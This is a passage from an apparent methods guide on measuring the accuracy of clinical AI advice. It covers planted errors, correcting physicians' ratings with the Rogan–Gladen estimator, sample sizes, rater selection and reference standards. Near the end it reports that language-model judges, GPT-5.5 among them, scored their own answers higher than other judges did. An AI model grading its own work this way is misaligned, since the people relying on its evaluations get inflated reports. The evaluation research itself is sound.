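An easier check is to replace the supporting material with something that can't support the advice. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* did this in ten cases, keeping the AI's recommended insulin dose but shuffling the explanation so that it attributed the wrong effects to the wrong features of the patient's case. Experts made sure that none of the shuffled explanations was plausible by chance, and the clinicians were not told about the change. An evaluator could do the same with citations by swapping them between cases. If ratings stay the same, the raters are probably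 responding to the presence of a source without reading it. It also helps to record whether raters open the sources, as Ding and colleagues did, since a rater who never opened a source can't have judged whether it supports the advice.

Blinding raters to the tool's name won't remove these effects, because raters still see the citations and explanations. An evaluator can put two tools' answers in the same format, but clinicians will eventually use each tool with its own display, so the evaluator should also test whether clinicians can spot each tool's errors in that display.

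## Measure the raters' errors and correct the score

Physicians who miss errors can still provide an estimate of accuracy if the evaluator knows how often they miss them. Epidemiologists make a similar correction when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. They measure how often the test is wrong in people whose true status they know, then adjust the estimate. An evaluator can treat a physician's judgement as a test for correctness and measure its errors by mixing answers known to be wrong with answers known to be right.

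### The correction

Raters judge an answer correct either because it is correct and they recognise it, or because it is wrong and they miss the error. If A is the tool's accuracy and P is the share of its answers that raters judge correct, then:

P = sensitivity × A + (1 − specificity) × (1 − A)

The first term is the correct answers that raters accept, and the second is the wrong answers that they accept. Solving for A gives:

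A = (P + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) reviews it. The numerator is P minus the share of answers that raters would accept from a tool that was always wrong. The denominator is the share they would accept from a tool that was always right, minus that same share. If raters accept right and wrong answers equally often, the denominator is zero and their judgements contain no information about accuracy.

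In the vignette experiment by Choudhury and colleagues, clinicians accepted 568 of 680 correct recommendations, a sensitivity of 83.5%, and rejected 374 of 748 wrong ones, a specificity of 50%. They were not asked whether the recommendations were correct, so acceptance has to stand in for that judgment here. With these figures, P = 0.5 + 0.335 × A.

| True accuracy | Share that raters accept |
|---|---|
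| 100% | 84% |
| 90% | 80% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 60% | 70% |
| 0% | 50% |

These raters accept half of a tool's wrong answers and reject one in six of its correct ones. Their acceptance rate would therefore overstate the accuracy of any tool that is right less than about 75% of the time and understate the accuracy of a better one. If a tool's accuracy fell from 90% to 60%, its acceptance rate would fall by only 10 points.

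Small decisions about the data can change the corrected score. For a tool whose advice raters accept 80% of the time, the corrected accuracy is 89% if the 50 unrecorded answers count as rejections, as in the figures above. If the evaluator leaves those answers out, sensitivity rises to 86.8%, specificity falls to 48.3%, and the corrected accuracy is 81%.

The formula can also give impossible results. All ten of MATEC's physicians gave it a favourable accuracy score. Even if each score had referred to a single answer, entering P = 100% with these error rates would give an accuracy of 149%. Edwards and colleagues explain that such values arise when the observed share could not have come from the assumed sensitivity and specificity. A result slightly above 100% may be due to chance, but 149% means that the error rates came from raters who behaved differently from MATEC's physicians, and rounding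 it down to 100% would hide this mismatch.

### How many ratings the correction needs

If raters accept 80 of 100 answers, the standard error of that share is 4 percentage points. The correction divides by 0.335, which multiplies the standard error by about 3, to 12 points. The corrected accuracy is 89%, with a 95% interval from 66% to the maximum of 100%. It would take about nine times as many ratings to bring the standard error back to 4 points, because standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of ratings.

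That calculation treats the raters' error rates as known exactly. Usually an evaluator has to estimate them, and Edwards and colleagues give the variance for that case:

variance of A = [P(1 − P)/n + A² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m + (1 − A)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/r] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

Here n is the number of answers whose correctness is unknown, and m and r are the numbers of known correct and known wrong answers used to test the raters.

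For an accurate tool, A² is much larger than (1 − A)², so uncertainty about sensitivity matters more than uncertainty about specificity. Suppose again that raters accept 80% of a tool's answers. If their specificity is 55% instead of 50%, the tool's corrected accuracy rises from 89% to 91%. If their sensitivity is 88.5% instead of 83.5%, the corrected accuracy falls from 89% to 78%. An evaluator who plants errors but never checks how often raters reject good answers can therefore be badly wrong about the tool's accuracy.

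A small set of known answers can make the correction useless. Edwards and colleagues apply it to a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) had a positive rapid test for HIV. The corrected figure is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points. Most of that uncertainty comes from the specificity, which was estimated from only 32 people without HIV. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one specificity was estimated from three examples, and three of the four corrected values were below zero.

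### Average scores need even more

The same reasoning applies to average scores. In the vignette experiment, raters scored accurate advice 0.77 points higher than inaccurate advice, so a fall in accuracy from 90% to 60% would lower the average by only 0.3 × 0.77 = 0.23 points.

Whether a study can detect this depends on how much individual scores vary. Choudhury and colleagues also report the gap as 0.419 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is 0.772/0.419 = 1.84 points. Their figures for the effect of case difficulty give the same answer (0.474/0.257 = 1.84). For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level:

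ratings per tool = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1.84² / 0.232² ≈ 990

The table compares this with two other ways to tell a tool that is right 90% of the time from one that is right 60% of the time, at the same significance level and statistical power.

| Method | Number needed per tool |
|---|---|
| Average trust score | About 990 ratings |
| Share of answers accepted | About 290 decisions |
| Checking answers against a reference standard | About 30 answers |

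Decisions work better than trust scores here because they separated right from wrong advice more clearly. This may be because participants won or lost points based on their decisions. Checking the answers directly is far more efficient than using either measure.

These numbers hold only if the ratings are independent, which they rarely are when one physician rates many answers. If a fifth of the variation in scores comes from some raters being more generous than others, 20 ratings by one person estimate the average about as precisely as 4 ratings by different people. Having the same physicians rate both tools removes much of this problem when comparing them, because a generous rater raises both averages. The evaluator should still calculate the interval by resampling whole raters instead of single ratings. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) similarly resampled whole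 papers when correcting the output of an automated classifier, because the comparisons within each paper were related.

### When nobody reports an error

Developers sometimes report that physicians found no dangerous errors. This is more reassuring if the physicians reviewed many outputs and would have noticed most dangerous errors.

Suppose first that they notice every error. If a share π of outputs is dangerous, the chance of seeing none in n outputs is (1 − π)ⁿ. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, set this chance to 5% to find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing none:

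upper 95% limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation, known as the rule of three, works for samples of more than about 30. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for medical treatments, but also advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. For raters, specificity measures this thoroughness. If raters notice only half of the dangerous errors, the true rate is twice the rate they report, so the limit doubles to about 6/n.

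| Outputs with no error noticed | Limit if raters notice every error | If they notice half | If they notice one in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 19% | 48% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 5.9% | 15% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 5.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.6% | 1.5% |

If raters notice only half of the errors, a study needs about 600 outputs in which they notice none to show that fewer than 1% of outputs are dangerous. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule of three also applies to subgroups. If only 30 of those 600 outputs concern pregnant patients, the rate of dangerous errors for them could be as high as 19%.

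Two raters who each miss half of the errors would together miss a quarter of them if their misses were independent, but half if they missed the same ones.

### How to plant errors

The evaluator needs cases with known answers, each paired with a correct recommendation and a wrong one. Each rater sees one of the two recommendations for each case, chosen at random, as in the X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues. This lets the evaluator measure sensitivity and specificity on the same cases. Raters should judge each recommendation separately, and the evaluator should decide in advance which scores count as "correct."

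If specificity is around 50%, 100 independent judgements of wrong answers are enough to estimate it to within about 10 points either way. Ten raters could supply 100 judgements if each saw ten planted errors, but people who see that many in one session may start looking for them. It seems safer to recruit more raters and give each about two errors in twenty answers, a smaller share than Biro and colleagues or Qazi and colleagues used. A team with only ten physicians would then have about 20 judgements, enough to estimate specificity only to within about 22 points either way.

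Realism is hard to achieve. Airport security systems project images of weapons onto X-rays of real luggage to keep screeners alert and measure how many threats they catch. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 of these images and judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. If screeners learn to spot the flaws, their detection rate no longer shows how well they would find a real weapon.

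The most realistic planted errors are mistakes that the tool has actually made. An evaluator can run it on cases with known answers and keep the wrong outputs. If there are too few, someone can alter correct outputs, changing as little as possible and keeping the tool's usual style. *LLM-assisted medical documentation* describes errors that are worth imitating because they look reasonable:

- a six-month follow-up for a glaucoma patient who needs to be seen after three
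- a missed interaction between two diseases or two drugs
- advice that used to be standard but is now out of date.

Clinicians outside the study can then try to tell the altered outputs from the tool's own mistakes. If they succeed more often than chance, the altered outputs need revising.

Planted errors should also cover different types and degrees of harm, because an average can hide a complete failure on one type. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) planted faults in records of AI agents doing clinical tasks. An automated grader caught 91% of them but accepted all 38 records where the agent had skipped a necessary laboratory check. People miss omissions too. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites one study in which physicians caught between a quarter and a third of planted omissions, and another in which clinicians found about half with the source document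 beside them.

Before the session, a clinician who is not a rater should grade how much harm each error could do. The report can then give separate catch rates for dangerous and minor errors, although these will be imprecise. *Telling Students to Evaluate Does Not Make It Happen* planted 12 errors of three types in a writing task for 639 participants, who caught 54% of them. Even with that many participants, it treats the results for each type as exploratory because there were only four errors of each.

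Raters shouldn't know how many errors there are or where to find them. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who had been told that the AI could make mistakes later said they had noticed some, compared with 82% of those who hadn't been warned. These figures are based on what participants remembered noticing rather than on the errors they caught, but they suggest that a warning can change how people read the advice. The consent form can truthfully say that some recommendations may be wrong, as with any tool, and that the researchers will explain the full design afterwards. An ethics committee should approve the concealment, and planted errors should never be used in the care of real patients.

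Researchers should debrief raters after the last rating, because feedback during the session teaches raters what to look for. Before revealing the planted errors, the researchers should ask whether anyone suspected them and which ones looked artificial. They should then explain every planted error and give the correct answer, so that nobody leaves believing a false recommendation, and let participants withdraw their data.

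### Where the correction fails

The correction assumes that raters catch the tool's natural errors as often as the planted ones. Suppose they catch 50% of planted errors but only 30% of natural ones, which are subtler. With a sensitivity of 83.5%, they would accept 79% of the answers from a tool that is right 70% of the time. The correction, using the 50% specificity from the planted errors, would put the tool's accuracy at 88%, which is further from the true 70% than the uncorrected 79%.

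Clinicians may well miss most natural errors. *One note in three* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, cites a vendor's preprint in which clinicians found errors in 6.2% of notes, while the vendor's automated reviewer flagged errors in 24.4% of the same notes. If the reviewer was right every time, the clinicians caught at most about a quarter of the faulty notes. But some of the flagged errors may have been false alarms, and the vendor has an interest in the result.

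Planting errors can also change the raters' behaviour. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to find a letter T among Ls, with a T in only 10% of the displays. In one version they added displays that all contained a T, with feedback after each, so that 25% of all displays had one. The students then found more of the Ts in the original displays. A later experiment suggested that the benefit came from making targets seem more common, not from the feedback. The benefit also applied mainly to targets that resembled the added ones.

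Searching for letters is very different from judging a care plan, but the same effect in physicians would make their specificity look higher than it is in ordinary use. If the planted errors were wrong drug doses, the effect might also make physicians better at noticing those but no better at noticing a missed diagnosis. An evaluator can check for this by giving some raters one planted error and others four. If the second group catches a larger share, the session is making raters more alert, and the measured specificity is probably too high for everyday use.

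A single specificity may also be misleading. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, physicians were much less likely to resist wrong advice when a citation seemed to support it. If a tool adds plausible citations to most of its errors, testing raters with planted errors that lack citations will greatly overestimate their specificity. The evaluator could correct the scores separately for answers with and without apparent support, then combine them, but each group would need its own planted errors and known correct answers.

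Comparing two tools is even riskier, because raters may be better at spotting one tool's errors than the other's. In the invented example of tools A, B and C, correcting the scores with the raters' sensitivity (95%) and specificity (40%) for A and B gives the exact accuracy of those two tools. Raters missed more of tool C's errors because its writing was persuasive, so the same correction raises its score from 93.5% to 96%, further from its true accuracy of 70%.

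### What researchers have learned from automated judges

Researchers increasingly use language models to mark other models' answers, and these automated judges make mistakes too. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, applied the Rogan–Gladen correction to such judges' scores. They simulated a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity that marked 1,000 answers, and estimated its error rates from another 200 answers whose correctness was known. Confidence intervals based on the judge's raw verdicts almost never contained the true accuracy, except where the two kinds of error cancelled out. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

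Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that the problem with tool C also occurs with real data. On a set of biology questions, the language model Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. A third model judged the answers and was much worse at telling right from wrong when the answers were Gemma's. Its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened the gap to 33 points, with an interval that excluded zero. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model, reporting them with their intervals, and making a weaker claim if the rates are poor or differ between models. This advice also makes sense when the judges are physicians.

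Alternatively, researchers can check a random sample of the tool's real answers against a reference standard and use the raters' error in that sample to adjust the score for the rest. Suppose raters accept 80% of the unchecked answers. In the checked sample, they accept 82% but only 76% are correct, so they overestimate accuracy by 6 percentage points, and the adjusted estimate is 74%. This method, called prediction-powered inference, doesn't require separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity, and it tests raters on errors the tool actually makes. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that in large samples this method is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction.

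Lee and colleagues object that prediction-powered inference gives biased results when the share of errors in the checked answers differs from the share in the rest. Planting errors in the checked set nearly always creates such a difference, so the Rogan–Gladen correction is better suited to that design. Prediction-powered inference is suitable when the checked answers are a random sample.

A team that has checked some answers could instead ignore the ratings and report the share of those answers that were correct. Lee and colleagues compared this with their correction and found that even in the most favourable case, with unlimited verdicts and equal sensitivity and specificity, a judge needs at least about 85% on both for the correction to be more precise. None of the seven language models they tested on one widely used benchmark was good enough.

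Clinicians like those in the vignette experiment fall far short of that standard. An improved version of prediction-powered inference gives unreliable ratings less weight, which keeps them from making the estimate much worse but also limits how much they can improve it. By Chen and colleagues' variance formula, if a tool is right 90% of the time, 100 checked answers plus an unlimited number of these clinicians' ratings would be about as informative as 107 checked answers alone.

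## Choose the raters and arrange the session

Correcting a score helps little when raters miss half of the errors, so an evaluator should first try to arrange a session in which they miss fewer. Researchers have tested several ways to do this, but have mostly measured how well raters agree or which tool they prefer, and seldom how many errors they catch. Some choices therefore still depend on the evaluator's judgement.

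### Specialists or likely users

Specialists seem better at noticing wrong advice. In the X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues, the gap between ratings of right and wrong advice was more than twice as wide for radiologists as for other physicians. AI output also seems to sway specialists less. In *ChatGPT in the diagnosis and management of complex polyneuropathies*, neurologists diagnosed real cases of nerve disease and then saw ChatGPT-4o's output. Non-specialists changed 21.8% of their answers, while specialists changed 9.1%. The non-specialists' accuracy on the leading diagnosis rose only from 63% to 65.4%, so most of their changes must have cancelled each other out or had no effect on that accuracy.

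Specialists don't necessarily give lower scores, though. In *When AI speaks like a specialist*, experts in inflammatory bowel disease rated the AI's answers 4.44 out of 5 for accuracy on average, while other clinicians rated them 3.96. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the experts recognised good advice that the others doubted or were more generous. Either way, a developer could have raised the average by about half a point by recruiting only the experts rather than only the other clinicians.

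The argument for choosing likely users as raters is that they know what would help them. A kidney specialist may be a poor judge of what a rural generalist needs. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, had 149 US physicians compare answers from four chat tools to questions in their own specialties. They acknowledge that matching questions to specialties favours judgements of accuracy and may worsen judgements of usefulness. It seems sensible to have specialists judge whether the advice is correct and likely users judge whether it is useful. Organisers can also plant errors in the advice to measure how many the users miss.

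### Sampled cases or the raters' own

When physicians bring their own cases, they know them well and the session resembles real use, but the mix of cases depends on who attends, as it did in the MATEC study. Randomly sampling questions that clinicians have asked in practice avoids this problem, although the source of the questions can still favour one tool. Feng and colleagues sampled a week of questions that physicians had put to OpenEvidence, and OpenEvidence came first. They point out that an earlier study with the opposite result took its questions from an organisation's ChatGPT system. Clinicians may bring different questions to different tools, so a fair comparison would draw questions from both tools or from a source connected with neither.

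Adding extra hard cases helps raters find more errors per hour, but it also lowers the tool's score. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had ten physicians mark five models' answers to 3,800 fill-in-the-blank questions. They deliberately took four fifths of these from questions where no model had reproduced the reference answer word for word. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right on 59% of those and 93% of the others, or 66% overall. With equal numbers of each, it would have scored 76%. An evaluator who adds hard cases should therefore report the two groups separately and weight them in the overall score by how common they are in practice.

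### The physician's answer first

If physicians write down their own answer before seeing the AI's, the evaluator learns what they would have done without it and where they disagreed with it. The disagreements are useful because Kayser and colleagues found that clinicians rated explanations as more useful when they agreed with the AI. If right advice didn't get higher ratings than wrong advice in the cases where physician and AI disagreed, the ratings probably reflect little more than agreement.

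The main drawback of asking physicians to answer before they see the advice is that it takes longer. They may also defend their first answer and mark down good advice. None of the experiments described so far randomly assigned physicians to answer first or to see the advice first, so how the order affects ratings is unknown. A reasonable compromise is to ask for a first answer on a random half of the cases, which would also measure that effect.

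### Hiding the source

Hiding which tool wrote an answer prevents raters from scoring the brand instead of the answer. This often seems to work, at least for a single answer in plain text. In *When AI speaks like a specialist*, the experts correctly identified only 34% of ChatGPT's answers and the other clinicians 31%. Blinding may not always matter, since Ben Shitrit and colleagues found no measurable difference between blinded and unblinded ratings, but it takes little effort.

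Raters may recognise a familiar style even when the tools' names are removed. Feng and colleagues removed the names and gave all answers the same layout. They calculated each tool's margin, the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's margin was 34 points among physicians with OpenEvidence accounts and 23 points among the rest. The account holders may have recognised its answers or just liked what they were used to.

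Citations can also reveal which tool wrote an answer, so the main analysis used answers without them. OpenEvidence's accuracy margin was 36 points when raters could see citations and 25 when they could not. Its sources may have been better, or raters may have recognized the tool from its citations. Asking raters at the end to guess which tool wrote each answer would help distinguish these explanations.

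### Time, references and permission to abstain

In the comparison of chat tools, physicians took a median of 127 seconds to read a question and two answers and rate the pair on five dimensions. That is barely enough time to read two long answers, let alone look anything up, so the physicians must have based most of their ratings on what they already knew.

Participants still made errors when they had ample time in Qazi and colleagues' trial and when they had a drug reference in Lyell and colleagues' experiment. An evaluator could give raters both and also require them to cite a source for their verdicts on a few randomly chosen answers.

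Raters also need a way to say they don't know, because their guesses would otherwise be recorded as if they were informed ratings. Philipp and colleagues let physicians abstain when they lacked the expertise to judge an answer. The median abstention rate was 2.7% on the easiest questions and 13.7% on the hardest.

### One score, several criteria or a list of errors

A single overall score is quick to give, but it doesn't show what the rater objected to. Separate criteria are more informative, though raters may let their general impression colour all of them (the halo effect). Physicians who saw no citations still preferred OpenEvidence for the quality of its sources by 39 points, its largest margin on any of the five dimensions. Some answers name guidelines in the text, which gave the physicians some basis for judging the sources, but part of that margin may come from the halo effect.

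Raters can also judge an answer one sentence at a time. *CQA-Eval* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared this with rating whole answers, using six physicians and 300 answers that physicians, GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 had written to patients' questions. Perfect agreement scores 1, and average correctness ranges from 0 to 1.

| | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 |
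| Agreement on relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Agreement on whether the answer mentions risks | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| Average correctness of physicians' answers | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| Average correctness of GPT-4's answers | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Average correctness of Llama's answers | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Seconds per answer | 239 | 460 |

Physicians' answers ranked last when raters scored whole answers and first when they scored individual sentences. Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters marked the physicians down for brevity, so the whole-answer score of 0.78 may be too low. But the sentence score of 0.99 may be too high, because a short answer can leave out something vital even if every sentence is true, and a rater who scores one sentence at a time cannot record the omission.

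The high agreement on correctness may also mainly reflect how rare errors were. Bologna and colleagues used a kappa that assumes raters guessing at random would use every category equally often. When they reduced each answer to a pass or a fail, kappa was 0.88, which means that two raters gave the same verdict 94% of the time. Two raters who each passed a random 97% of answers would agree just as often. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), pairs of annotators checked 972 statements for factual accuracy, and agreement was only 0.51 on a measure that allows for unequal use of the categories.

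The most useful form probably has raters mark each wrong statement and say how much harm it could do, then answer one question about the whole answer, such as what it should have included but didn't. Bologna and colleagues found that judging three sentences per answer gave similar averages to judging six, and took about as much effort as scoring the whole answer. Judging three sentences is enough for comparing averages but not for finding dangerous advice. If an eight-sentence answer contains one dangerous sentence, a rater who judges three at random will skip it five times out of eight.

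### Scores or paired comparisons

A strict rater and a generous one may disagree about whether an answer deserves a 3 or a 5 and still agree that it is better than another. This is the main argument for showing raters two answers and asking which they prefer.

The best direct test of paired comparisons against scoring by criteria used lawyers. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model write legal documents at three intended levels of quality and asked 51 lawyers to judge them. Rankings from paired comparisons matched the intended order closely (an average correlation of 0.91), while scores against expert-written criteria barely did (0.15). A comparison took a median of 1.9 minutes, and a criteria score took 4.7. In individual comparisons, the lawyers chose the document intended to be better only 67% of the time, so the close match depended on pooling the judgments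 of about 17 lawyers per task.

It is unclear how far this applies to errors in medical advice. The documents differed in qualities such as depth, precision and nuance, and the researchers did not plant mistakes in them. The better documents also tended to be longer. After repeating some comparisons with the lengths reversed, the researchers estimated that length was associated with about two thirds of the lawyers' preference for the better documents. Length may be part of quality in legal work, but a physician can prefer the longer of two care plans without checking either for errors.

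### What pairing gave in a comparison of four chat tools

Feng and colleagues collected 1,156 blinded paired ratings in June 2026. The table gives each tool's margin for accuracy. The first column covers only answers without citations, and the other two also include answers with citations.

| Tool | Accuracy margin (points) | When its answer was longer | When its answer was shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
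| OpenEvidence | 24.7 | 35.9 | 17.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 | 7.1 | −20.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 | 6.1 | −25.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 | 2.1 | −23.2 |

Comparing answers in pairs took physicians about two minutes per rating and produced a clear winner, OpenEvidence, which stayed ahead whether its answers were longer or shorter. GPT-5.5's last place is harder to interpret, because every tool did worse when its answer was the shorter one, and GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons.

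None of these figures says how often any tool was right. To see why, imagine raters who never make a mistake. They prefer the correct answer when only one is correct and otherwise call the pair equal. Then:

margin of A over B = P(A right, B wrong) − P(A wrong, B right) = accuracy of A − accuracy of B

Cases where both tools are right add equally to both accuracies, so they cancel out of the margin between them. Even with perfect raters, a margin of 25 points would fit tools that are right 95% and 70% of the time, or 45% and 20%. Real physicians also prefer some correct answers to others, so the margin doesn't reliably give the difference in accuracy either. Physicians judged OpenEvidence more accurate than GPT-5.5 in 45% of their direct comparisons and less accurate in 15%. They rated the two about equal in the other 40%, and in some of those comparisons both answers may have contained the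 same mistake.

Ranking two answers doesn't show how accurate either one is. An evaluator can recover some of this information by asking raters after each comparison whether either answer is wrong or unsafe. Independently checking a random sample of the answers would then provide an estimate of their overall accuracy.

OpenEvidence helped to plan the study's data collection, ran it and paid the physicians, but none of the authors is affiliated with the company. They fixed the statistical analysis in advance, the statistician did not know which tool was which, and they published the questions, answers and ratings. OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians, of whom 149 (1.2%) completed the evaluation, and about half of those 149 had OpenEvidence accounts.

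*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes the dispute over the earlier NYU Langone study, in which general-purpose models beat OpenEvidence. In one part of that study, 3 of 12 blinded physicians scored each answer to 100 real clinical questions. OpenEvidence accused the researchers of an undisclosed conflict of interest, and the researchers stand by their results and disclosures. The two studies used different questions, raters, model versions and rating methods, so nobody can yet say which difference reversed the result, and ratings by blinded physicians evidently aren't enough on their own to settle the ranking.

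### How many raters it takes to get a stable score

Researchers often report agreement as an intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers. The rest comes from differences between raters and from chance.

In *A patient-derived benchmark for evaluating large language models in connective tissue diseases* (2026), Kremer, Knitza and colleagues asked five rheumatologists to rate answers from three language models and Google Search to 80 patient questions. The raters had no training for the task. The intraclass correlation was 0.109 for one rater and 0.379 for the average of five.

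The second figure follows from the first. Set the total variation in one rater's scores to 1, so that 0.109 comes from the answers and 0.891 is noise. Averaging k raters leaves the differences between answers unchanged and divides the noise by k:

reliability of the average = 0.109 / (0.109 + 0.891/k)

For five raters, this gives 0.109 / (0.109 + 0.178) = 0.38. The general version is the Spearman–Brown formula, where r is the figure for one rater:

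reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Solving it for the number of raters needed to reach 0.8, a common target, gives:

k = 0.8 × (1 − 0.109) / (0.109 × (1 − 0.8)) ≈ 33

The 95% interval for r runs from 0.091 to 0.129, so the number of raters needed could be anywhere from about 27 to 40. Few evaluations have that many raters for each answer. A study that reports only the reliability of the average rating can make its individual raters look more consistent than they are.

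The agreement figure can be low even when raters are careful, if the answers are similar in quality. Here the average correctness scores were all between 1.23 and 1.98 on a scale where 1 is best, so raters had little difference to detect. If the answers had varied twice as widely in quality and the noise had stayed the same, the figure for one rater would have been 0.33. Adding some obviously bad answers therefore raises the agreement figure without improving the raters' judgment.

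Replacing the raters might not help much either. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) examined physicians' verdicts in a large medical AI benchmark and found that which physician did the rating explained only 2.4% of the variation. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no detectable effect. Clearer cases should help a little, since missing context and ambiguous wording explained about 3% of the variation.

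### Why raters can agree and be wrong

The calculation above counts everything the raters have in common as a difference between answers, so if they all miss an error and give the answer a high score, that score looks reliable.

An evaluator who chooses raters by how well they agree can pick the pair that catches fewer errors. Suppose two pairs of physicians judge 100 answers, of which 20 are wrong, and everyone accepts the 80 correct ones. In the first pair, both physicians miss the same 12 errors, so they agree perfectly, with a kappa of 1, but catch only 8 of the 20. In the second pair, each physician misses 6 different errors. Their kappa is only 0.50, but each catches 14 errors and together they catch all 20.

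For the same reason, a majority vote can hide errors that some raters noticed. If each of five raters independently has a 30% chance of noticing an error, at least one will notice it 83% of the time, but a majority will notice it only 16% of the time. Even a single rater's objection is therefore worth checking, though many will be false alarms. If each rater rejects correct advice as often as the clinicians in Choudhury and colleagues' experiment did, at least one of the five will object to 59% of correct answers.

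### Discussion among raters

Discussion could help raters separate real errors from false alarms, since a rater who has spotted a drug interaction can show it to the others. It could also let a confident senior physician talk colleagues out of a correct objection. None of the 2026 studies described here compared verdicts before and after discussion, so its effect on accuracy is still unknown. Raters should score the advice independently before they discuss it, and the evaluator should keep the scores from both before and after the discussion.

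Philipp and colleagues instead added another physician's vote when the initial ratings produced no majority, which happened for 2,770 of 18,000 answers. The extra vote resolved 2,537 of them, mostly because a third vote breaks almost any tie between two people, whether or not it is right.

### Automated judges as substitute raters

A language model can mark thousands of answers cheaply, and if it has a good answer to compare them with, it can mark them almost as well as a physician. Philipp and colleagues tested nine models. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with the physicians' majority verdict about as well as a single physician agreed with the majority of the other nine (kappas of 0.69 and 0.71). But the task was much easier than judging a care plan, because the questions had short answers and the physicians could see a reference answer while marking.

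Model judges did worse on the longer answers in the comparison of chat tools. Feng and colleagues had the three general-purpose models rate the same pairs as the physicians. The models generally agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best, but not on the order of the other three. Averaged over the five dimensions, the correlation with the physicians' ranking was 0.47 for Gemini, 0.27 for Claude and −0.20 for GPT-5.5. Combining the three models' ratings gave −0.07. These figures are rough because, with only four tools to rank, swapping one pair changes such a correlation by about 0.33.

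GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, which the physicians had ranked last. Philipp and colleagues found the same tendency in four of the five models that graded their own answers. The four scored their answers 8 to 16 percentage points higher than models from other families did. The judges also rarely expressed doubt by abstaining. Seven of the nine abstained on no more than about 0.5% of answers, and the best never did.

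Language models may also avoid extreme scores. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) had models score patients' clock drawings, a test for cognitive impairment, from 0 to 5. The models tended to give the worst drawings a 1 and the best a 4. Showing GPT-5 thirty scored examples did not remove the problem. Scoring drawings is very different from judging medical advice, but a model with the same tendency would give dangerous advice a low score instead of the lowest one.

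It is therefore safer to use an automated judge alongside physicians than to replace them with one. The judge can flag specific statements for a physician to check, including some that every human rater accepted. For a multi-agent tool, the judge should come from a different model family than any of the agents.

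## Establish accuracy with a reference standard

Even careful raters in a well-run session only give opinions, so measuring accuracy still requires a reference standard. Five kinds are available, each with a weakness.

| Standard | An answer is correct if it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed diagnosis | names the disease that later tests, surgery or pathology established | Leaves out patients whose diagnosis stayed uncertain, and doesn't cover treatment |
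| Later outcome | would have led to a good result for the patient | The outcome reflects the treatment the patient actually had, and luck |
| Guideline agreement | follows published recommendations | Guidelines go out of date and suit unusual patients badly |
| Recorded team decision | matches what the patient's own clinicians decided | The team may have been wrong, or may have had several good options |
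| Expert panel | matches what specialists decided before seeing any AI output | Panels are expensive, and their own knowledge limits them |

Outcomes are the hardest standard to use, though they may look like the most objective. Suppose a stroke patient's doctors withheld a clot-dissolving drug that the AI recommended, and the patient was left disabled. Nobody can tell from the record whether the drug would have helped or caused a fatal bleed. Comparing outcomes fairly requires a trial that randomly assigns patients to care with or without the AI. The studies below relied on the other four standards.

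### A stroke tool tested on real cases

*A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) tested a tool for patients with ischaemic stroke, in which a clot cuts off blood to part of the brain. One agent summarises the case, and a second takes the model through four diagnostic steps that follow clinical guidelines. A third makes it choose one of four answers: dissolve the clot with a drug, remove it through a catheter, give standard medical treatment, or conclude that the patient has a different condition.

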